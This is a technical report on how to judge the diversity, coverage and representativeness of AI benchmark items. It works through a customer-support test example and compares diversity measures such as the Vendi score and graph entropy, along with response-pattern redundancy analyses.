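# Diversity, Coverage and Representativeness in AI Benchmarks

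## What makes a set of test items good

An AI benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. It consists of a collection of questions or tasks and a metric for the answers. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024), a framework for grading benchmarks, adds a condition from earlier work that a community of researchers must have adopted the collection as a shared way of comparing methods. An item is a question or task together with the rule for scoring answers to it. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and benchmarks also appear in policy, for instance in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act.

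Most people who read a benchmark score care about the target domain, the larger range of questions that the items stand in for, rather than the items themselves. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its 2026 document AI 800-3. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the fixed set of items, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions. Inferring generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy requires assuming that the items represent the population, which can be false even when every item is sound.

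Suppose a company wants an AI model to answer the messages customers send to its support desk. Of these messages, 70% are about billing, 25% about faults and 5% about cancellations. These messages are the target domain. A test item is one message plus the rule a grader uses to decide whether the reply resolves it.

### Checks on single items

Benchmark builders usually check two things. One is item validity, meaning that the item is well formed, has a correct answer key and follows the benchmark's specification. A billing item fails if the message leaves out an amount needed to answer it, or if the key gives last year's refund period. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used this kind of check to compare human-written benchmarks with ones generated by a language model. They counted a generated item as valid if it followed the guidelines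 of the original human-written dataset. For example, a question about negation had to concern the negated statement and depend on something that statement implied.

The other is difficulty, or how often the tested models fail the item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measure it using classical test theory, a long-standing branch of exam statistics. For each item *i* they compute *p<sub>i</sub>*, the average proportion of the maximum score that models achieve, so a high *p<sub>i</sub>* means the item is easy. They also measure discrimination with *r<sub>i</sub>*, the correlation, across models, between the score on item *i* and the total score on all the other items. They computed both for 567 items of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, using the answers of 66 models. One item had an *r<sub>i</sub>* of 0.84. Two others had values near or below zero,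 and on these, models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. A wrong answer key or an ambiguous question can cause this.

Both checks apply to one item at a time. A reviewer can validate an item without seeing the others, and *p<sub>i</sub>* doesn't depend on them. Discrimination does use the rest of the test, but only to tell strong models from weak ones. A builder can therefore divide the items among reviewers and discard the ones that fail, but the items that remain could all be the same question.

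### Properties of the whole set

Diversity is how much the items in a set differ from one another. A builder can calculate it from the items alone, given some measure of difference. Coverage is the share of the target domain's parts that the items test, so calculating it also requires a list of those parts. Representativeness is how closely the mix of items matches the mix in the target domain. To calculate it, the builder also needs to know each part's share of the domain, which must come from records of real use.

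Suppose the support desk is choosing between two models. Model A resolves 90% of billing requests and 60% of requests on every other topic. Model B resolves 60% of billing requests and 90% of requests on every other topic. The two models' average is 75% on every topic, so no topic is harder than another. Billing makes up 70% of the desk's real requests, so A would resolve 0.70 × 90 + 0.30 × 60 = 81% of them and B would resolve 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 90 = 69%, which makes A better by 12 points. The desk tries three test sets of about a hundred items each, all valid.

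The messages in the billing set vary widely in wording, but all of them are about billing. On this set, A's expected score is 90 and B's is 60. The order is right, but the gap is 30 points instead of 12, and the set leaves 30% of the desk's work untested.

The equal set has the same number of distinct, differently worded messages from each topic. It is diverse and leaves no topic out. Its expected scores are 70 for A and 80 for B, so the desk would buy the wrong model.

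The repetitive set has 70 billing messages, 25 faults and 5 cancellations, in the true proportions, but each group is a single message repeated with trivial changes. A model that can handle one of the billing messages can handle practically all of them, so the score depends on only three requests. If the builder picked those three at random, A's expected score is still 81, but the standard error is 24 points, compared with about 4 for a hundred distinct messages in the same proportions. One time in ten, A fails the billing request and cannot score above 30. If the two models also succeed and fail independently of each other, B scores higher than A in 39% of such sets, compared with about 2% of sets with distinct messages.

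| Test set | Diversity | Coverage of topics | Representativeness of topics | Expected score, A | Expected score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing set | High in wording, none in topic | 1 of 3 | Poor | 90 | 60 |
| Equal set | High | 3 of 3 | Poor | 70 | 80 |
| Repetitive set | Very low within each topic | 3 of 3 | Exact | 81, with wide scatter | 69, with wide scatter |
| Real requests | | | | 81 | 69 |

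Suppose topic *k* makes up a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of real requests and a share *v<sub>k</sub>* of the test set, and a model's pass rate on it is *a<sub>k</sub>*. The model's expected score is Σ *v<sub>k</sub>a<sub>k</sub>*, but its expected pass rate on real requests is Σ *w<sub>k</sub>a<sub>k</sub>*, so the skewed mix causes an error of Σ (*v<sub>k</sub>* − *w<sub>k</sub>*)*a<sub>k</sub>*. Since both sets of shares add up to 1, the error is zero if the model is equally good at every topic, and it can be large only if pass rates differ widely between topics. Repetition among test items doesn't change this expected error, but it makes scores vary more around their expected value.

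These verdicts depend on how one divides the domain. The repetitive set is representative only when the domain is divided by topic. Real customers have many billing problems and describe them in many ways, so dividing the domain by kind of problem would show that the same set is narrow and unrepresentative.

A representative mix is not always the best choice. A measured pass rate of 60% has a standard error of 22 points with five distinct cancellation messages, and about 9 points with 33. A desk that mainly wants to know whether a model can be trusted with cancellations would do better with the equal set, with results reported by topic. High diversity can also come with implausible or out-of-scope examples, as Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*. For example, adding a question about gardening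 to the support-desk set would make it more diverse without improving it.

Reading a handful of items will not reveal any of this. Truong and colleagues generated test prompts for social workers in US schools, who use chatbots to think over what they have seen in classrooms. Six of the workers reviewed five prompts from each of two generated sets. They could be definite about single situations, and one reported having seen every one of them in a classroom that year. They could not reliably judge properties of the whole set from five examples, and the researchers left diversity out of that part of the analysis. Yet one of the two sets contained no prompt that interpreted a child's behaviour through the child's "brainstate", an idea from the workers' shared training that they often use. The same problem would arise at the support desk, where five messages drawn at random from a perfectly proportioned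 set would include no cancellation 77% of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>).

### Two meanings of "validity"

In psychological testing, "validity" has a wider meaning that includes coverage and representativeness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that a test was at first considered valid for whatever it predicted. Content validity then added the question of whether the test samples its domain. A textbook chapter, *Content validity*, quotes a 1995 definition that says the elements of a test should be "relevant to and representative of the targeted construct". A construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as reading ability. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, in *Validity evidence based on test content*, list four elements of content validity: how the test's makers define the domain, how well the test represents it, how relevant the content is, and whether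 the makers developed the test appropriately.

In 1989 Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, combined content validity and other kinds of validity into a single concept. His 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* sets out six aspects of that concept, including content. He held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores, not of the test itself. He named two major threats to it. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test omits important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also depend on something else, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers fail it. The billing set underrepresents the construct if the desk takes the score as a measure of skill at support work, but the same score may be good evidence of skill at billing questions. Some theorists concluded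 that "content validity" is a misnomer because content is not an interpretation, and Sireci and Faulkner-Bond concede that this is logical.

Messick thought a test should cover all the important parts of a domain, not just include relevant tasks, and should sample those parts by what he called functional importance. He allowed this to be judged either by what people actually do in the domain, as a job analysis would record it, or by what sets experts apart, which he expected to favour different tasks. For the support desk, sampling by what people do gives 70, 25 and 5%. Sampling by what sets experts apart might give a set full of disputed cancellations that only experienced staff can settle. Representativeness, as defined above, means sampling by what people do.

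Machine learning papers use both the wide and the narrow sense of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses the psychologists' definition of content validity, which concerns whether the tasks represent all important aspects of the phenomenon. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for searching benchmark items, treats content validity as coverage. A user fixes a skill such as writing code, varies one facet such as the programming language, and checks how many relevant items the tool finds for each variant. Truong and colleagues place both coverage and diversity under content validity, and realism under ecological validity.

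Gill and colleagues, by contrast, call an item valid if it follows the guidelines. By that standard all three support-desk sets are 100% valid, including the one that never mentions a fault. Two papers can therefore both report high validity while measuring different things. The rest of this report uses *item validity* only in Gill and colleagues' narrow sense, and refers to coverage and representativeness by name.

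Gill and colleagues acknowledge what the narrow sense leaves out. They write that they examined validity and complexity (here their word for difficulty) and left diversity, coverage and representativeness to future work, as "tertiary" but still important aspects. That ranking is open to doubt, because in the support-desk example the mix of items alone puts the worse model first, while item validity and difficulty stay the same.

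### What BetterBench asks about the mix of items

General checklists for benchmarks include few criteria on these properties. Reuel and colleagues drew up 46 criteria from the literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. Fourteen concern a benchmark's design, 10 its implementation, 19 its documentation and 3 its maintenance. A benchmark earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each. Eight of the 46 relate to diversity, coverage or representativeness, most of them indirectly.

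| Criterion | What it requires | Property it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Design 4 | Description of use cases and types of user | Representativeness, by describing the target domain |
| Design 6 | Use of the subject's own literature | Coverage and representativeness |
| Design 12 | Several wordings of the same input | Diversity, of wording only |
| Documentation 5 | Task categories and the reasons for choosing them | Coverage |
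| Documentation 7 | Limitations, including tasks and contexts left out | Coverage |
| Documentation 11 | Data sources and methods of collection | Representativeness |
| Documentation 14 | Analysis of how representative the data are | All three |
| Documentation 15 | A standard format such as a data card | Coverage, by exposing gaps |

Documentation 14 is the only criterion about representativeness. Full marks require a detailed account of the sampling procedure, quantitative measures of population coverage, and a discussion of biases and limitations. The score depends on what developers report rather than on how representative the items are, so a lopsided benchmark can earn 15 if its developers analyse the imbalance thoroughly, while a representative one earns 0 if they never discuss the matter. Reuel and colleagues also leave this criterion out of their shorter checklist for developers.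 Design 12 rewards testing whether a model is robust to wording, which doesn't require a varied set of requests. Ten wordings of one billing question would test this while covering only one request.

Reuel and colleagues say that judging construct validity would take deep analysis by experts in each field, which they did not attempt, so their scores don't measure it. Their usability score is an equally weighted average of 32 criteria for implementation, documentation and maintenance. Only one of these, Documentation 14, is devoted to representativeness, and when all 32 apply, it can change the score by at most 15/32, or about half a point out of 15. MMLU scored 5.5, the lowest of the 24 benchmarks they graded, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. The representativeness criterion can account for at most half a point of that gap.

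## Measuring how varied the items are

Reuel and colleagues ask developers to describe their items but give no formula for measuring how varied those items are. Ecologists and economists have used such formulas for decades, and machine learning researchers have adapted several of them to text. The formulas often differ on which of two sets is more diverse, partly because "diversity" refers to more than one property.

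### Variety, balance and disparity

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) traced the word "diversity" through ecology, economics, energy policy and other fields, and found that it always referred to some combination of three properties. Variety is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly the elements are spread over them. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Increasing any one of these increases diversity if the other two stay the same, but none is enough alone. Twenty species of beetle are less diverse than a slightly smaller number of species that includes reptiles and mammals. An electricity system that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three similar sources.

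Variety and balance are easy to combine. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, explains that ecologists compute an effective number of categories, which is the number of equally common categories that would be just as diverse. If category *i* has a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the elements, the effective number is exp(−Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*), the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. The support desk's real requests, at 70, 25 and 5%, have 2.1 effective topics. The equal set has 3, so it is more diverse in topic than the requests it represents.

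This formula belongs to a family, the Hill numbers, whose members differ in how much weight they give to rare categories. Another member, 1/Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*², gives them less weight and puts the desk's requests at 1.8. A test set that is half billing and half faults, with no cancellations, has an effective number of 2 under both formulas, so it is less diverse than the real requests under the first and more diverse under the second. Stirling doubted that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way. He also pointed out that the results depend on how the categories are drawn. "Renewable energy" can be one category or can be split into wind, solar, hydro, tidal and several more.

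Researchers often account for disparity with the Rao–Stirling index, Σ *d<sub>ij</sub>p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>*, where *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the distance between categories *i* and *j* and the sum counts each pair once. All these formulas require categories, and the Rao–Stirling index also requires distances between them.

### Counting words

Many benchmarks have no reliable topic labels, so researchers measure diversity from the text itself. The simplest measures count words.

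Distinct-*n* is the number of different *n*-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) divided by the total number of *n*-grams. Word-frequency entropy is the Shannon entropy calculated from each word's share of all the words in the set. It is high when the set uses many words about equally often. The compression ratio is the size of a text file divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier occurrence, so a repetitive file shrinks a lot, and a high ratio means low diversity.

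Distinct-1, word-frequency entropy and compressibility can all rate two messages about the same problem as more varied than two messages about different problems. Suppose two customers write "Why was I charged twice?" and "My card shows two payments for one order." They have the same problem, but all 13 words are different, so distinct-1 is 1. Two others write "How do I cancel my broadband?" and "How do I fix my broadband?" One wants to cancel and the other has a fault, but only 7 of the 12 words are different, so distinct-1 is 0.58. Word-frequency entropy is also higher for the double-charge messages, at 2.56 compared with 1.91, and the broadband messages would compress more.

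Each of these statistics also has its own quirks. Distinct-*n* tends to fall as a set grows, because new items reuse common words, so it is biased against large sets. Word-frequency entropy doesn't change if a builder copies every item ten times. Gzip searches back only 32 kilobytes, so it misses duplicates that are further apart. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, set such statistics aside because they capture only surface variation. Surface variation is still worth checking when a writer or language model may have used one template throughout.

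### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text. Developers usually train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers treat texts with a similarity of 0 as unrelated. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so it runs from 0 to 2.

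The measure that researchers use most is mean pairwise distance, the average distance over all pairs of items:

2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> *d<sub>ij</sub>*

This is the Rao–Stirling index with every item as its own category, apart from a factor that depends only on the number of items.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended the ecologists' effective number to items without labels. Their method has three steps:

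1. Fill an *n* × *n* matrix *K* with the similarity of every pair of items. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself.
2. Divide the matrix by *n* and find its eigenvalues *λ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *λ<sub>n</sub>*. These show how much of the set lies along each of *n* independent directions. For a suitable similarity function, cosine similarity among them, they are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares.
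3. Take the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ *λ<sub>i</sub>* ln *λ<sub>i</sub>*).

If a set consists of unrelated groups of identical items, the non-zero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set, which makes small cases easy to work out.

| Four items | Non-zero eigenvalues | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 | 1.00 |
| Two identical pairs | ½, ½ | 2 | 0.67 |
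| Three copies and one other | ¾, ¼ | 1.75 | 0.50 |

For three copies and one other item, the entropy is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562, and exp(0.562) is about 1.75. The repetitive set at the support desk has a hundred items but only three different messages. If those messages are unrelated, the eigenvalues are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the Vendi score is only 2.1. The score also accounts for partial similarity, so two items with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.75 items.

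To compute graph entropy, one divides each item's distances to all the others by their total, so that they add up to 1, and takes the entropy of the result. The score is the sum of these entropies over all items. For *n* items, it is highest, at *n* ln(*n* − 1), when every item is equally far from all the others.

The three measures disagree sharply on some simple sets of a hundred items.

| Set of 100 items | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Graph entropy |
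|---|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1.00 | 100 | 459.5 |
| Ten unrelated messages, ten copies of each | 0.91 | 10 | 450.0 |
| Two unrelated messages, 50 copies of each | 0.51 | 2 | 391.2 |
| Two opposite messages, 50 copies of each | 1.01 | 1 | 391.2 |
| Near-copies, every pair 0.01 apart | 0.01 | 1.1 | 459.5 |

Mean pairwise distance is slightly higher for two opposite messages with 50 copies each than for a hundred unrelated messages. Pairs within a cluster are 0 apart, pairs across the clusters are 2 apart, and slightly more pairs are across clusters than within them. Texts rarely get exactly opposite embeddings, so a builder is unlikely to meet this reversal in practice. The row with ten messages is more worrying, because a set that is nine-tenths duplicates still gets 91% of the score of a set with none. Friedman and Dieng found a real case of this among computer-generated molecules.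 One generator's samples ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but as the least diverse by the Vendi score. The samples contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, which the average hid because similarity between clusters was low.

The Vendi score for the opposite messages is also wrong, at 1 instead of 2. With cosine similarity, every row of the matrix is either the same as the first row or the same with its signs reversed, which leaves a single non-zero eigenvalue. A builder could rescale the similarity to run from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving. The opposite messages would then score 2, but the hundred unrelated items would score 19 instead of 100, because every pair would have a similarity of 0.5. Friedman and Dieng warn more generally that an oversensitive similarity function makes all sets look diverse, while an insensitive one makes none look diverse.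 Random noise can also score high, so they advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

An "effective number" computed from real embeddings doesn't necessarily match any count a person would make. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, a paper on a software tool for these measures, applied the Vendi score to recordings of 327 sentences. The score was 12.6 when two speakers shared the reading and 26.5 when five did. With cosine similarity, the score also has a ceiling, because the matrix can't have more non-zero eigenvalues than each embedding has numbers. A model with 384-number embeddings can't give a score above 384, however large and varied the benchmark.

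Graph entropy fails on the near-copies, which get the same score as a hundred unrelated items, because dividing each item's distances by their total removes all information about how large those distances are. The same happens to a lesser degree with real data. The emb-diversity paper compared the grammar of Dutch, Danish, Swedish and German with that of Dutch, Hungarian, Basque and Yoruba. Mean pairwise distance was almost five times as high for the mixed group (0.375 against 0.079), while graph entropy rose only from 4.0 to 4.3.

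van Dam has an objection that applies to every measure built on pairwise similarities. He imagines three industries that each employ three occupations. In one version, all three industries share the same occupation, which makes seven occupations in total. In the other, each pair of industries shares a different occupation, and there are only six. The similarity between any two industries is 1/5 in both versions, so the Rao–Stirling index is 4/15 for both. The Vendi score, computed from those similarities, is 2.9 for both. Yet the version with seven occupations is arguably more diverse, and van Dam's own measure, which uses the full list of occupations, gives it 2.08 against 1.89. If the industries were test items and the occupations were the skills needed to answer them, a builder would want to know about the missing skill, and no table of similarities would reveal it.

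### Tests on sets of known diversity

These measures can fail in many ways, so they need testing. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for choosing training data, lists a language model's judgement as one of three main ways to measure diversity, along with distances and clustering. Researchers could test the formulas against such judgements, but Su, Wegmann and colleagues note that these depend on the model and the prompt. Human judgements are costly, can reflect the quality of the texts as well as their diversity, and are feasible only for small sets. The school social workers in Truong and colleagues' study had the same difficulty with five prompts.

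Su and colleagues therefore built datasets whose diversity they controlled. They collected 21 embedding-based measures from the literature and sorted them into four families by how they work. Some names had been used inconsistently. For example, "Remote-Clique" was the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and the mean in another. Their benchmark for the measures is called EmbDivBench.

| Family | What the measures use | Members | Best member on Wikipedia text |
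|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | Pairwise distances, directly | Mean and sum of pairwise distances, energy, diameter, bottleneck, sum diameter, sum bottleneck, Chamfer distance | Chamfer distance, 0.82 |
| Geometry-based | The spread or volume of the cloud of points | Convex hull volume, span from centroid, span from medoid, cluster inertia, geometric mean of standard deviations, log-determinant | Cluster inertia, 0.85 |
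| Distribution-based | How the points are distributed, often through an entropy | Vendi score, Rényi kernel entropy, DCScore, bins entropy, MagArea | Vendi score, 0.77 |
| Graph-based | A network that links the points | Minimum spanning tree (MST) dispersion, graph entropy | Graph entropy, 0.88 |

Some of these measures are closely related. The ordinary Vendi score corresponds to the Hill number of order 1, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to the other Hill numbers. The version of Rényi kernel entropy that Su and colleagues tested is the logarithm of one of these extensions.

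Each test in EmbDivBench is a sequence of five datasets in which one of Stirling's components changes and the other two stay fixed. Every dataset has 10,000 elements. For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50 in steps of 10. For balance, the shares of 50 categories range from equal to strongly skewed. In the most skewed dataset, one category has half the elements and the next four together have 30%. For disparity, the 50 categories belong to 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 broader groups. Categories in the same group lie close together, so disparity increases with the number of groups. The researchers repeated every sequence with five random seeds.

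They used two kinds of data. The simulated data are points from artificial clusters in a 384-dimensional space, where the researchers could set each component exactly. The natural data are sentences from English Wikipedia. A category is a topic such as anthropology, and a group is a broader domain such as the humanities. MiniLM, a small embedding model, turned each sentence into a list of 384 numbers. Topic labels are a rough guide to what a sentence means. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% did not fit their topic. This rate didn't vary much with the level of diversity, so the mismatches should make differences between datasets less clear without changing how the datasets rank.

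Each measure's score is Spearman's rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the true ordering. A score of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Swapping two neighbouring datasets lowers the score from 1 to 0.9. The figures in the table above are averages over the three components.

On the simulated data, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on every component and varied little between seeds: mean pairwise distance, log-determinant, the Vendi score, Rényi kernel entropy, DCScore and graph entropy. No measure did this on Wikipedia sentences. There, the average for mean pairwise distance was about half what it was on the simulated data, and log-determinant's score on disparity fell from 1.00 to 0.24. Graph entropy did best overall with 0.88, slightly worse than the score for an ordering with one pair of neighbours swapped in each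 sequence. Disparity was the hardest component on both kinds of data.

Su and colleagues also looked for a measure that isolated a single component, with a correlation of at least 0.9 on that component and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the others, and found none. So if a benchmark's diversity score rises after its builder adds items, the builder still needs labels to tell whether the new items added topics, evened out the coverage of existing ones or covered more distant subjects.

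Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They recommend graph entropy for measuring balance, or when no single component of diversity matters most. The Vendi score is their second choice in both cases, and it takes about a fortieth of the computing time. For variety, they suggest Chamfer distance, the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, or MST dispersion, the total length of the shortest network that connects all the items. They also choose MST dispersion for disparity, calling it the best available option but not a reliable one.

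Anyone following these recommendations still needs to look for duplicates. Chamfer distance is zero for any set in which every item has an exact copy, no matter how many different items there are. MST dispersion works fairly well on the five sets of a hundred items, giving 99 for the unrelated items, 9 for the ten messages and about 1 for the near-copies. But extra copies add nothing to the length of the network, so the repetitive set gets the same score whether its three messages appear 70, 25 and 5 times or equally often.

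### How far the results carry over to benchmarks

The choice of embedding model affects the results considerably. Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia tests with two much larger models, Qwen3 and E5. Mean pairwise distance tracked both variety and balance poorly with MiniLM and moderately well with Qwen3. With E5, it tracked balance well but variety poorly. Graph entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM but 0.50 with Qwen3. Its average over the three models was 0.61, compared with 0.70 for MST dispersion, so the researchers prefer MST dispersion for measuring disparity. A model trained to represent writing style could not detect differences in meaning. Measuring only meaning can also miss differences in style. The emb-diversity paper compared essays by human and machine writers and found the two sets about equally diverse in meaning but far apart in style.

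EmbDivBench also tests only whether a measure puts datasets in the right order, and graph entropy shows why that is a limitation. In the emb-diversity paper, the researchers started with 1,000 lines of news and replaced some with scientific abstracts, then code-hosting text, then YouTube text, keeping the total at 1,000. The Vendi score rose from 90 to 203. Graph entropy went from 6898.4 to 6902.2, with a small dip on the way, and its maximum for 1,000 items is 6906.8. A builder can perhaps rank two sets by graph entropy, but can't tell from it whether the difference is large. One of the nine researchers who tried the tool complained that its documentation gave little help with this, and the developers added a section on it.

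All the natural data in EmbDivBench are single English sentences of 100 to 300 characters, whereas a benchmark item may be a long passage with a question, or a programming task with several files. Many embedding models cut off text beyond a fixed length, so two items with the same long passage but different questions after it could get identical embeddings. The emb-diversity tool avoids the cutoff by splitting long texts and combining the embeddings of the pieces, but EmbDivBench did not test whether the measures still work on longer texts. Its datasets also all have 10,000 elements, and several measures, including graph entropy, grow with the size of the set. A builder comparing a benchmark of 500 items with one of 5,000 would have to draw samples of equal size first.

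*SSP-Bench* (2026), a method for building tests of safety, security and privacy, selects items by a weighted sum of difficulty, separability (how well items distinguish models), novelty and diversity. It measures diversity as the smallest distance between any two selected items, which Su and colleagues call the bottleneck. This measure describes a whole set poorly, because one pair of near-duplicates brings it close to zero. On the Wikipedia data it was zero at all five levels for nearly every seed, so the researchers could not compute a correlation. It makes more sense as a rule for selection, where raising it means removing the closest pair. Even so, a hundred clearly distinct billing questions would score higher than a set that covers every topic but contains one duplicate.

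*The Measure of All Measures* proposes metrics for comparing existing benchmarks on hardness, separability and diversity. It applies them to suites for mathematics, coding, general knowledge, instruction following and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. Diversity here concerns whether a benchmark has enough topical and linguistic coverage for a developer's use case.

The EmbDivBench results suggest caution about any single diversity score. Topic and language are different dimensions, and an embedding model that captures one may miss the other, so a combined score could rise because of new wording while the topics stayed the same. Mathematics and agentic suites also have items of very different length and form, and nobody has shown that embedding measures rank sets of such different items correctly. Whether a benchmark is varied enough for a use case also depends on the target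 domain. For example, a developer with a support desk could find that a benchmark with a high diversity score contains no cancellation requests.

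## Items that models pass and fail together

The support desk's two messages about double charges share no words, but a model that can resolve one can probably resolve the other. A builder who has already run several models on the items can look for related items by checking which ones the models tend to pass or fail together.

An item's response pattern is the record of which models answered it correctly. If five models try an item and only the first, second and fourth succeed, its pattern is 11010. The patterns of a whole benchmark form a table with a row for each item and a column for each model, and the average of a column is that model's score. An item is redundant when it adds little information about the models beyond what other items provide. In the extreme case, two items have identical patterns across many models, so the second adds no information about those models.

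In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure text redundancy as the similarity between two items' embeddings, and what they call ranking redundancy as the correlation between two items' results across models. Their method for shrinking benchmarks, EssenceBench, first goes through the items in order and drops any that is too similar to an earlier one on either measure.

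Two items can have similar patterns of passes and failures without testing the same skill. Nearly every model passes very easy items, so these items have similar patterns whatever subjects they cover. Items on unrelated subjects can also match because strong models pass both and weak models fail both. Comparing patterns is more informative when the models are about equally good overall but have different weaknesses.

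### A diversity score that depends only on accuracy

The Hamming distance between two response patterns is the share of models that passed one item and failed the other. Patterns 11010 and 11001 differ for two models out of five, so their distance is 0.4. The average distance over all pairs of items is the "knowledge diversity" score in BenchMaker, a benchmark generator that Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*.

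This average can't detect redundancy, because it depends only on how many items each model got right. Suppose there are *n* items and *k* models, and model *j* passes *c<sub>j</sub>* items. The model adds 1/*k* to the distance between two items if it passes one and fails the other. It passed *c<sub>j</sub>* items and failed *n* − *c<sub>j</sub>*, so there are *c<sub>j</sub>*(*n* − *c<sub>j</sub>*) such pairs, no matter which items it passed. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in total. Writing *a<sub>j</sub>* = *c<sub>j</sub>*/*n* for the model's accuracy, the average distance is

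2/(*kn*(*n* − 1)) × Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c<sub>j</sub>*(*n* − *c<sub>j</sub>*) = 2*n*/(*n* − 1) × (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *a<sub>j</sub>*).

This formula doesn't depend on whether the models passed the same items or different ones. For example, two models might each pass two of four items. If the items' patterns are 11, 11, 00 and 00, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail, the items form two pairs with identical patterns. If they are 11, 10, 01 and 00, no two items match. The average distance is 0.667 in both sets, but several other measures differ between the sets.

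| Measure | 11, 11, 00, 00 | 11, 10, 01, 00 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Hamming distance | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Effective number of patterns | 2 | 4 |
| Mean distance to the nearest other item | 0 | 0.5 |
| Vendi score, with similarity = 1 − Hamming distance | 2 | 2.8 |

The average measures how close the models are to 50% accuracy. On a large benchmark, it is about 0.18 if every model scores 90% and 0.50 if every model scores 50%, so making an easy test harder raises its "diversity" even if the items become no more varied. Copying items barely changes the average. If every model scores 70% on a hundred items, the average is 0.424, and copying each item ten times only lowers it to 0.420.

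The mean absolute correlation between items, which Wang and colleagues use, also detects redundancy. With four models and the patterns 1100, 1100, 0011 and 0011, every pair of items is either perfectly correlated or perfectly opposed, and the measure is 1. With 1100, 1010, 0101 and 0011, it falls to 0.33. Without the absolute values, both sets would average −0.33, because when all items are equally difficult the signed average also depends only on the models' scores, which are the same in both sets. However, correlation is undefined for an item that every model passes or every model fails.

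The effective number of patterns has the opposite weakness. Twelve models can produce 4,096 different patterns, so a few chance errors can make two redundant items look distinct. Measures that treat near-matches as similar, such as the Vendi score, are less affected by this.

### Evidence from four benchmarks

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compared response patterns on four benchmarks, using models that are now old, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

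| Benchmark | Task | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or neither | 1,200 | 12 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of an event | 1,005 | 13 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 1,221 | 14 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarise a news story | 1,150 | 8 |

To test whether the patterns were more alike than expected by chance, they shuffled each model's results among the items, which kept the model's score the same but broke any link between items. They then compared the similarities in the real table with those in many shuffled tables. On ANLI and CommonsenseQA, the most similar pairs of items (the 95th percentile) were more alike in the real table than in the shuffled ones, with a *p*-value of 0.0009 on all three similarity measures. On HellaSwag, the difference appeared at the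 75th percentile but not at the 95th. When they tested the whole distributions, they found a clear difference on all three benchmarks.

The average Hamming similarity, however, gave no significant result, with *p*-values of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.53. Shuffling a model's results doesn't change its accuracy, so by the proof above, the average is the same in every shuffled table as in the real one. A test based only on this average would therefore miss the relationship between the items.

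The significant results are weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem, because shuffling also removes differences in difficulty. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are easy, half are hard, and the models otherwise succeed and fail independently. The easy items will have similar patterns of passes and failures, so the shuffling test will detect a connection even though no two items share a skill. A stricter test would keep both the number of passes for each item and the number for each model fixed. Ecologists shuffle tables of species and sites this way. Applied to a benchmark, their method swaps two models' results on a pair of items when each model passed only the item the other failed.

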